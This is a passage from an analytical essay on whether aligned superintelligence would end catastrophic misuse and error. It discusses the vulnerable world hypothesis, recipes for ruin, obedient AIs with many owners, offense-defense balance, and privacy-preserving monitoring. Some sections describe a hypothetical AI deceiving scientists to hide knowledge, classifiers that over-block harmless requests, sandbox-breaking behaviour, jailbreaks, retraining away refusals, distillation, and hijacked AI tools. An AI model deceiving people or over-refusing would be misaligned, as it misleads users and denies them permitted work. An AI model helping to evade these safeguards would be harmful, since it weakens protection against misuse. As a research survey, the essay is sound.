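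Errors that disable the safeguards are also dangerous, but they're easier to prepare for. If an operator mistakenly replaces the aligned AI with an old unaligned version, an independent fingerprint check could block the file, and a separate aligned copy could isolate that version if the check failed. One mistake would then not be enough to disable the safeguards, but the company would have to keep the check and the separate copy out of the same operator's reach, and not remove them after years without problems.

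These remedies also protect only the releases that go through them. A power company may accept slow updates and constant review because a blackout would ruin it, but a small laboratory in a hurry may not, and it could make a fatal mistake with equipment that no superintelligence has inspected.

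## The argument that access to powerful capabilities stays dangerous

A laboratory that no superintelligence has inspected can cause a catastrophe only if it can make something destructive enough. Nobody knows whether cheap technology can ever be that destructive. Some writers think that it probably can, and that AI would give many more people access to such technology even if the leading AIs were aligned.

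### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck has kept humanity from drawing one so far, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

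In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which powers nuclear reactors and bombs. The bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In a thought experiment called "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass.

Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed every university physics department, some of the students forced out would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway.

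Governments could then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance, with harsh punishments for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another, though later generations still remember how to make them.

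The hypothesis itself is more general. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Weak preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
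- **Weak global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Such a disaster would not be existential in itself, because the survivors could recover. Bostrom mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but uses the lower threshold because devastation could already justify drastic prevention. Evidence for the weaker version is therefore only partial evidence for the stronger one.

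Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What makes the technology dangerous | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It carries a hidden risk, so discovering it leads by default to accidental devastation | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet |
| 1 | It is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization | Easy nukes |
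| 2a | It gives powerful actors both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that the attacker can expect to survive |
| 2b | It gives very many actors an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one |

Type 1 is misuse by outsiders. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. An AI that dissuaded half of them would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number of users needed to devastate civilization is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 5,000 prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 users are needed, and the chance of that is log 2 ÷ log 10,000, or about 7.5%. Bostrom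 similarly estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by 5 or 10%.

Type 0 is honest error, where a superintelligence's better calculations should help most. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. Before the first nuclear test, scientists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

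Better calculations help only if people wait for the results. Bostrom imagines that the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom classes that case as ambiguous between types 0 and 2a, because the incentives would be partly to blame. Two countries racing to deploy a new technology could likewise ignore an aligned AI's warnings, each fearing that the other would deploy it first.

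Type 2b is a problem even if everyone has an obedient AI. Suppose skipping some safeguard saves each household money, and civilization collapses if half of them skip it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt that many. Each household's obedient AI would help it skip the safeguard.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it's false. Even if it is true, civilization could survive by leaving the semi-anarchic condition, and an aligned superintelligence could help by providing much better policing and governance. The hypothesis therefore doesn't rule out that such an AI could eliminate the risks of human error and misuse. But if the hypothesis is true, an AI that only gave good advice, and left policing and governance as they are, would probably not be enough.

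### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies a more extreme hypothesis to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The dangerous technology in Bostrom's hypothesis may be expensive, and may leave most people alive. Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90% of people. The argument has four main premises:

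1. Deep understanding of the world is dual use, meaning that it serves both helpful and harmful ends.
2. A superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery, including the discovery of any recipes for ruin.
3. Unrestricted AI systems are easier to build than restricted ones, so they will spread.
4. Society's defences won't speed up to match.

If all four are true, aligning a particular AI doesn't remove the danger, because anyone it refuses can eventually go to another.

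Nielsen's main example of dual use is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern biology but also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds that the ability to control something often includes the ability to push it in either direction. For example, researchers who learn how to make a treatment's side effects milder may also learn how to make them worse. Nielsen calls this a heuristic, and accepts that we can learn whether deeper understanding does more good than harm only from evidence about our particular universe.

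The second premise depends on what remains to be discovered. Nielsen points out that a "very slow-moving species" found all the threats we know about, and that a superintelligence might search a hundred times faster. Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, according to Nielsen, bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at a much lower cost.

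Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build because understanding reality is a clear, objective goal, whereas people disagree about what an AI should refuse to do. Armies, companies and open-source developers will all choose different restrictions. Restrictions can also be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to give far more help with dangerous biology.

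That experiment shows how weak the restrictions are on a model that anyone can download and retrain. A superintelligence whose owners kept its weights secret would be harder to alter, and it could help guard those weights. Nielsen's premise would then depend more on whether other people could build their own superintelligence, which they probably could in time unless somebody stopped them.

Nielsen accepts that people usually deal with the dangers of new technology as they arise, and expects this to keep working in the short term. But many defences require the whole of society to change, as fire safety did, so they improve only as fast as institutions do. A sudden advance can also surprise experts. Admiral William Leahy, who said he was speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

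Someone also has to want to use the recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Its leaders predicted the apocalypse and later tried to bring it about. The cult's attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but did much less harm than it intended. Nielsen worries that AI will increase the "supply of apocalyptic competence". Most such groups have so far failed partly because their members weren't very capable, and a superintelligence willing to help would remove that obstacle.

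### Whether an aligned AI would let such a technology appear

One objection is that a recipe for ruin may not exist. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the research organisation RAND argues that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people believe. This is a good reply to the claim that extinction would be easy, but a weaker one to Bostrom's hypothesis, because a technology could kill 15% of people without coming close to killing everyone.

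Nielsen replies that great destruction doesn't always take great effort, since one person with a match can cause a billion dollars of damage. But even burning down a city is far less destructive than ruining a civilization. Nielsen also describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thought recipes for ruin were extremely unlikely. Nielsen thought they were likely, and neither could prove their view.

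Doubts about each candidate don't settle the question either, because small risks add up. Suppose research by superintelligences produces 1,000 powerful new technologies, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being a recipe for ruin. There would then be a 63% chance that at least one of them is. These figures are invented, but faster research would clearly produce more technologies that could turn out to be recipes for ruin.

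An aligned AI could choose which technologies to develop. Nielsen believes that people will never invent most possible technologies, because there are too many, so the choice of which to pursue matters. Bostrom recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. He considers a general halt to invention hopeless, and doubts that changing the order in which technologies arrive would be enough where protection remains much harder than destruction. An AI might still prevent the problem by refusing to develop the dangerous technology at all, if nobody else could develop it.

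One reader of Nielsen's first essay suggested giving AI the principle that it shouldn't develop technology that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader argued that people have often recognised such dangers early, and that a superintelligence should also be able to. Szilard thought of the chain reaction several years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. More recently, a group of biologists publicly abandoned a line of research after concluding that it could lead to mass extinctions.

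I think the best reply to the premise about dual use is that people often want the product of a discovery more than the knowledge behind it. A patient needs a medicine, not the AI's full model of human biology, and the medicine is usually much harder to turn into a weapon. A superintelligence could therefore provide many of the benefits of its discoveries without publishing them.

Refusing has drawbacks, however. *Alignment is confinement*, a response to Nielsen on the blog interfluidity, argues that an AI devoted to human welfare might spend much of its effort hiding what it knows. It might even deceive scientists to stop them from making a dangerous discovery themselves. People would then no longer direct their own progress, even if the AI let them believe they did, a position the post compares to that of pets.

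The AI could avoid deception by refusing openly, but that leads to Szilard's problem. If it answers 9,999 questions about some area of chemistry and refuses one, a clever chemist knows where to look. It could hide the danger better by also refusing a hundred harmless questions, but it would then withhold more knowledge that people could use. If the discovery is easy enough to make without AI, refusal only delays it.

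The reply also works better for a value-aligned AI than for an instruction-following one, which refuses only while its commanders want it to. Nielsen expects armies in particular to reject an AI that refuses to investigate some subjects, and an army that can build its own AI doesn't have to accept one that refuses.

### The charge against alignment work

Nielsen also argues that much alignment research has made catastrophe more likely. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. OpenAI tried it with GPT-2, and it made later chatbots more polite and reliable. That played a large part in the success of ChatGPT, which helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it anyway to make their products attractive.

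According to Nielsen, this work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities without preparing society any better for them. Nielsen fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and desperately hopes to be wrong. Nielsen thinks people who want to help should usually work on safety that the market won't provide, such as better institutions and defences. Nielsen doesn't oppose alignment, but considers it only part of making superintelligence safe.

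Nielsen's two claims about the market partly conflict. If companies will always find enough people to do alignment work, one more researcher adds little to safety and speeds up AI very little. That supports the advice to work on something else, but gives much less support to the charge that ordinary alignment researchers are increasing the danger. The charge could still apply to the few who invented the most important methods.

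The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence will end up controlling everything, alignment really is the goal. Nielsen replied that even then, alignment would serve a larger goal and the market would supply plenty of work on it. Nielsen also thinks such work has made it possible for one AI to take control sooner, while making that outcome less likely, but admits that the matter is complicated.

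The charge is about how superintelligence comes to be built. If an aligned one already exists, who sped up its arrival no longer matters for this question, but how well people have prepared still does. If a race brought superintelligence ten years earlier, people would have had ten fewer years to build the institutions that might control its owners.

### Obedient AIs with many owners

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd expects the first AGIs to follow instructions. If the people in charge of them don't stop others from building AGI, more and more people will own one that can keep improving itself. Eventually one owner, not necessarily a doomsday cult, will order an AGI to hide, build its own factories, become more capable than its rivals and attack them. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably win, and that the result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

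Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if all attack, but whatever the others do, each player does better by attacking. Players who meet repeatedly can punish an attack in the next round, but they can't if the first attack decides everything.

More owners make peace less likely to last. If each of n owners independently has a chance p per year of ordering an attack, the chance of T peaceful years is (1 − p)^(nT). If p is 0.1%, the chance of a peaceful century is 41% with nine owners, and the chance of even a peaceful decade is only 37% with 100 owners. The real odds may be worse, because owners who fear an attack have more reason to attack first.

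One commenter objected that Herd's fears conflict. Herd thinks a first strike would probably win, but also that the first owners of AGI would struggle to stop anyone else from building it. The commenter argued that if a first strike can defeat every rival, the first owners can use the same means to stop others from building AGI. If stopping others is too hard, an attacker won't be able to prevent new rivals from appearing either.

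Herd agreed that both acts require the same capabilities but argued that people differ in their willingness to use them. Good people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so they may wait until a protective act becomes even more dangerous. Someone cruel has less reason to wait, so the worst owner will tend to act first and control the future.

This answer works partly because an attacker may count ruling a ruined world as success, while a protector wants to leave people alive and free. But the objection weakens Herd's argument, since it means the first owners may have a period in which they could prevent disaster. Herd later concluded that they would probably attempt a protective act, even a risky one, before AGI spread widely. Herd also came to think humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely without some new way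 of cooperating.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that obedient AGI is dangerous even if it doesn't spread. Whoever operates it would gain far more power than any existing technology provides, and somebody would almost certainly abuse that power eventually. They might wage war or establish a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A dictator might also hand more and more control to the AI, until the AI ruled in a way that no human had intended.

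Friederich considers misaligned AI mainly a step risk, which nearly disappears once people know how to align AI and do so, and obedient AI mainly a state risk, which lasts as long as the AI does. Even if the obedient AI's first operators are kind, power may corrupt them or someone worse may replace them. If a new leader took over every eight years and each had a 2% chance of becoming a tyrant, there would be about an even chance of at least one tyrant within 280 years. A single tyrant could use a superintelligence to make the tyranny permanent.

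Several operators might keep one another in check, as nuclear powers do, but Friederich notes that deterrence would be much harder because an AI could attack covertly, whereas a nuclear attack crosses an obvious line. Laws could restrict who may use the AI and for what, but an AI that obeys its operator would not resist an operator who broke them. Friederich compares such an AI to an army that puts its leader's wishes above the law.

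Friederich therefore proposes AI that no individual can command, developed over several generations as a shared social project. He calls it "unaligned" because he defines alignment as doing what the operator wants, but it would be close to a value-aligned AI. His argument is strong against relying permanently on an AI that simply obeys, but it doesn't show that an AI with good values of its own would create the same danger.

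### Limits on access and a lead in computing power

The first owners of superintelligence could try to stop it from spreading. Seth Herd hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium on new AGI, share the benefits of their own AGI to win support, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd also expected the US government to recognise AGI's importance for national security, and hoped it would do so early enough to slow the spread, perhaps together with China.

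Starting early matters because AI becomes cheaper to build. If a superintelligence costs $10 billion at first and the price halves every year, it will cost less than $10 million after ten years. A ban that initially had to cover a few governments and large companies would then have to cover thousands of organisations. Nuclear weapons have been easier to limit because the material for them is still scarce. An equally lasting limit on AI would probably require control over the chip supply or increasingly close surveillance.

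A working limit on access would answer Nielsen's claim that unrestricted systems will spread. But Nielsen thinks other parties will also build superintelligence unless one organisation achieves totalitarian dominance. A treaty among several governments might limit access without such dominance, though each would have to trust the others not to build superintelligence in secret. Even if the limit succeeded, the few remaining owners would hold the power that Friederich fears.

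Alternatively, powerful AI might spread while responsible governments and companies keep far more computing power than any attacker. They could run more copies of their AIs, search for dangerous technologies and prepare defences before anyone else discovered them. An attacker with one data centre might have little chance against defenders with a thousand, so this is a reasonable reply to the claim that defence won't keep up.

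How much this lead helps depends on how much of the defence is intellectual work. Suppose an attacker needs two years to develop a weapon, all of it spent on computation. Defenders who start at the same time with a thousand times the computing power could discover the same weapon in less than a day. If they can then design and install a defence in six months, they will have about 18 months to spare. If factories need three years to make the defence, the attacker will strike a year before it is ready. Extra computing power also doesn't help if no defence is possible.

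*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) argues that defenders are also at a disadvantage because they have to obey the law, while attackers can break it. An attacker may also need to succeed in only one field, such as computer security or biology. If defenders have a 99% chance of succeeding in each of ten fields, and the outcomes are independent, they have about a 90% chance of succeeding in all ten. The post recommends several layers of defence, but concludes that the balance between offence and defence is uncertain and that a world with many AIs might face an existential threat even if alignment were solved.

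The defenders' lead could also frighten other countries. A government that builds enormous data centres for defence may seem to be preparing a first strike, particularly if the same AIs could carry one out. Its rivals might then build more data centres of their own, or attack before the lead grows.

Even an overwhelming lead protects people only from those who don't control it. If a president commands most of the world's computing power and decides to cancel an election, the same advantage that would have stopped a terrorist will help the president stay in office.

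## Defences against misuse that need no single guardian

People can guard against misuse without giving one government or one AI power over everyone else. AI companies can refuse dangerous requests, programmers can repair flaws before attackers use them, builders can make it harder for a disease to spread indoors, and automatic monitors can look for weapons without revealing everything else they see. Thousands of separate organisations could run these defences, and an outsider might have to get past several. The defences offer much less protection against the people in charge of a superintelligence, who can change what it refuses and whom it watches.

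### Refusing requests and limiting access

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Fable's safeguards are classifiers, programs that sort requests into allowed and blocked. They block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and a weaker Claude model answers those requests instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). They also look for patterns across several requests, which could expose the sect member who poses as a vaccine researcher and asks for a lethal virus one harmless-looking piece at a time.

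Classifiers inevitably block some honest people too. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks probably stopped harmless work.

The skills that find and repair a security flaw can also exploit it. But defenders need the best tools, so cutting everyone off can make people less safe. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raised this problem in June, after the sudden shutdown of an earlier model, Fable 5. Vetting is meant to reduce the problem, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams.

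The US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a classifier that stops this technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against one known technique, but attackers can try again or invent another. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The company can lower that chance by closing an account after a few suspicious requests.

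A superintelligence should be much harder to fool than a classifier. It might notice that a supposed vaccine researcher's questions don't fit any plausible vaccine. But a real researcher and an impostor may sometimes need the same answer, and then the AI has to know who is asking. Vetting helps, although a vetted organisation may still employ someone dangerous or have its passwords stolen.

These safeguards also require the company to keep the model on computers it controls. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers, nobody can look for patterns across requests, and the company can't withdraw access. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing, as Esvelt's group did for a few hundred dollars.

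Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open model may not work for long either. Nielsen discusses Evo 2, a biology model from the Arc Institute. Its developers kept viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so the model is very bad at designing human viruses. But the institute released the weights and the training code, and Nielsen thinks further training could almost certainly undo the precaution. Some people would have a good reason to do that, since gene therapies use modified viruses to reach human cells.

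Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully protect its abilities. In distillation, someone trains another model on the first one's answers, and the copy can gain its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale, and that its latest protections cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security. At those rates, data that once took a month to collect would take between ten months and about eight years, unless the copier found another way to get it.

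Refusal and limited access therefore mainly delay misuse. The length of the delay is uncertain, partly because the developer may want to sell the model widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered its first Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public, with new safeguards.

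### Finding and fixing flaws first

Defenders with early access to a powerful AI can use it to find weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. One recent success involved HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures prove that a message or file really comes from its stated sender. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the next round of its selection process (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

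In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys, so users would need keys twice as long for the same protection. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company told HAWK's designers in June, and nobody had to replace any software because HAWK wasn't in use. The designers withdrew it from the process because a secure version would be too inefficient to compete.

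However, the AI was only slightly ahead of human experts. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes one of HAWK's designers saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later the same week.

Checking what an AI has found can take longer than finding it. The same model took a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic adds that AI already finds software bugs faster than people can confirm and repair them. An aligned superintelligence could do much of the confirming and repairing, and formal verification could rule out some kinds of flaw.

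A theft in October 2026 exposed a different weakness. Hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Binance, the hackers deceived an employee with a fake job interview, then used one of the company's own AI tools to get closer to the systems that authorise payments (The Block, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool*, 2026).

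Finding more software bugs might not have prevented this, because the hackers exploited a person's trust and a tool that already had access. If an AI tool obeys whoever controls an employee's account, anyone who takes over the account also controls the tool. This is a practical case of Herd's question about how an AI can verify that an order comes from its commander. A superintelligence might have noticed that the employee was suddenly making strange requests, but it would have needed permission to refuse them or alert somebody, and it would also have been a more valuable tool to hijack.

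According to The Block, Binance had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Even if only one other attack succeeded, stopping 57 out of 58 did not prevent a large theft. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen money, and replaced nearly all of the affected assets. A defender who fails to stop an attack can sometimes recover money this way, but can't recall a virus that has already spread.

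### Whether AI help to both sides cancels out

Attackers will have AI too, but if it helps both sides equally, the balance between them may not change. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds the historical record reassuring, partly because a graph of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city, but no government has used one in war since 1945. The graph could look the same whether attacks are hard to carry out or are easy but leaders fear retaliation.

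Equal help can favour either side, depending on how much effort they are already making. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a simple model of software flaws. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs all the flaws it finds. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the attacker can still use A × (N − D)/N flaws on average. The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

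| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 95 | about 5 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly all of the attacker's discoveries still work. As the defender comes to find most of the flaws, the attacker has fewer left to exploit. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds five. If AI made both sides ten times as productive, each would find 50, and the attacker would gain a great deal. If it then doubled their productivity, the defender would find all 100 and the attacker would have none left. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and with equal effort, the defender has to find about 99 before the attacker can expect to have fewer than one.

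Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A wall along half of a border does little good if an army can go around it, so completing the wall is worth far more than building the first half. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German plan of attack exploited the gap. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have been better protected.

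Extra investment will eventually favour the defender only if a well-defended point holds, defenders can defend every point, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. One missile in 100 will get through. If the enemy fires ten, the ship will probably survive. If the enemy fires 1,000 and the ship fires 2,000 interceptors, about ten missiles will get through, even though the ratio is the same. More interceptors per missile would help, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could surround itself with a wall of them, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

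Software seems more promising for defenders, but programmers add new flaws, and a stronger AI can find some that a weaker one can't. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models to look for bugs. Each round left fewer and subtler bugs, but Mythos 5.2 still found them at roughly twice its predecessor's rate, a Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security. A defender who has fixed every flaw one model can find may still be vulnerable to an attacker using the next one.

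Different AIs may also find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this to help the defender, because the attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has also found. In the extreme case, if both have the same model and the defender uses it first, the attacker finds only flaws that the defender has already repaired. The flaws that current models find don't overlap that much. One security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

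AI that helps both attackers and defenders is therefore unlikely to help them equally. In software, defenders probably win in the end if they get the best AI first and can repair flaws faster than programmers create them. An aligned superintelligence could help meet both conditions, especially if it also wrote most new software. A gradual transition could still be dangerous, because attackers may benefit most when AI can find many flaws but not nearly all of them.

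Biological attacks are harder to assess, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave them to later research, but their conditions suggest that broad defences would work better than narrow ones. A vaccine usually protects against one germ or a few related ones, and there may be far too many possible germs to vaccinate against each. A good air filter removes nearly any airborne germ, and the number of buildings that would need filters is large but finite.

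### Securing the surroundings

People deal with fire mainly by making their surroundings harder to burn, rather than by trying to make matches that can't light curtains. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or over $900 per person, according to Nielsen. That money pays for safer materials, compliance with the fire code, and fire detection and response. Nielsen suggests that people could protect themselves against engineered diseases in a similar way. This would work even if the attacker's AI helped, so it would usefully complement limits on access.

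Protecting buildings against disease might be affordable. Nielsen repeats an observation, probably first made by Carl Shulman, that laboratory space secure enough for work on dangerous airborne germs costs very roughly $1,000 a square foot, about the same as property in San Francisco. The comparison suggests that a rich society could protect most of its buildings if it were frightened enough. Filters and better ventilation would cost much less than building to laboratory standards.

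Such measures can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, all indoors, and that filters prevent 90% of infections in the buildings that have them. If half of all buildings have filters, each infected person still infects 2.2 others, so the epidemic keeps growing. If more than five sixths have them, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic dies out. This assumes that infections occur evenly across buildings. An attacker might start in a crowded place without filters, but the disease would then have to spread through the rest of the city.

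Public health services can add other layers of defence, such as routine tests of sewage for unfamiliar germs, stores of protective masks, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Nielsen also mentions a more speculative idea from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the company Red Queen Bio. People would wear devices that detect threats around them and adjust their immune systems in real time. This could be much faster than a vaccination campaign, but devices that can adjust millions of people's immune systems would also attract hackers, and a faulty update could make wearers ill.

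The fire comparison has limits. Most fires are accidents, whereas people who misuse technology deliberately can look for ways around the defences. Societies also wrote their fire codes after many fires that were terrible but survivable. They might not get the chance to learn from an engineered plague, although a superintelligence could partly make up for this by simulating outbreaks and testing defences against them.

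Whether a new weapon is ruinous can depend on which defences already exist. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a germ that devastates one population may barely affect another that is already immune. An aligned superintelligence that discovered a danger could therefore help people build the protection before it told anyone about the threat. But Nielsen also worries about "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. If someone found a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, an example Nielsen considers implausible, the only protection would be to stop people from developing the technology. Cases like this make the vulnerable world hypothesis so troubling.

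### The delay before a defence is everywhere

A newly invented defence protects no one until people install it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that technology advanced as it did between 1925 and 2025, but that everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Inventions would appear at the same rate, but officials, builders and voters would have a tenth of the time to respond. AI could have a similar effect by speeding up research much more than it speeds up institutions.

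Suppose people discover one dangerous technology a year and need three years to install defences against each. On average, three dangers will lack a complete defence at any given time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but installation still takes three years, that number rises to 30. To bring it back to three, people would have to install each defence in less than four months. Aligned AI could help by designing defences that are easier to make and by running the factories, but it would still need access to millions of buildings whose owners might not want the work done.

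Replacing even software can take years. NIST asked for additional signature schemes in 2022 and was still comparing nine of them in May 2026. The AI that weakened HAWK took 60 hours. A comparable flaw in a scheme that banks and governments already used would leave them exposed until they switched, and some old devices might never get the update. Announcing the flaw too soon would help attackers, but a defender who kept it secret would have trouble explaining why everyone had to hurry.

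Installing defences faster also makes mistakes like CrowdStrike's more likely. Testing each repair for a week gives attackers time to exploit the flaw, but an untested repair could do more damage than the attackers would have.

### Monitoring that preserves privacy

Until a defence is in place everywhere, someone has to look for people who might exploit the gaps. Ordinary surveillance collects everything and searches it, which gives whoever runs it enormous power. Searches that use cryptography and careful design can reveal much less.

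Consider a manufacturer that makes DNA to order and a health agency that keeps a list of dangerous sequences. The manufacturer doesn't want to reveal its customers' research, and the agency doesn't want to publish its list. They can still check an order:

1. Both use the same public rule to turn any sequence into a number, its fingerprint.
2. The manufacturer scrambles the order's fingerprint with a secret key and sends the result to the agency.
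3. The agency scrambles this again with its own secret key and sends it back.
4. The agency also scrambles the fingerprints on its list with its key and sends them to the manufacturer, which scrambles them again with its own.
5. The manufacturer compares the results, which now all have both layers of scrambling. If the order is on the list, two of them will be identical.

The method works because the two layers give the same result whichever is applied first. In a toy version, each side raises the fingerprint to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The manufacturer's power is 3 and the agency's is 5. An order with fingerprint 2 becomes 8 and then 16. A list entry with fingerprint 2 becomes 9 and then 16, which matches the order. An entry with fingerprint 3 becomes 13 and then 12, so it doesn't match. Real systems use numbers so large that working backwards should be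 impractical. However, a scrambling method could turn out to be weaker than its designers believed, as HAWK did.

The agency never learns what the customer ordered, and the manufacturer learns only whether there was a match. But the check can detect only what is already on the list, so something has to read and understand the records to spot a new danger.

A superintelligence could search a laboratory's records for signs of misuse without letting people see them. The laboratory could run a sealed copy on its own computers. The copy would read orders, equipment logs and experimental notes, but could send out only one yes or no each day. That is 365 bits a year, enough to spell out about 46 letters, so the copy could leak hardly any of the laboratory's research. The laboratory could check the copy's cryptographic hash to confirm that it was the version everyone had agreed to.

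Companies are already trying a simpler form of this. Anthropic normally keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes an alternative for business customers, in which automated monitoring checks requests and answers stored on the customer's own systems. Help Net Security reports that a few firms, including the payments company Stripe, are testing it.

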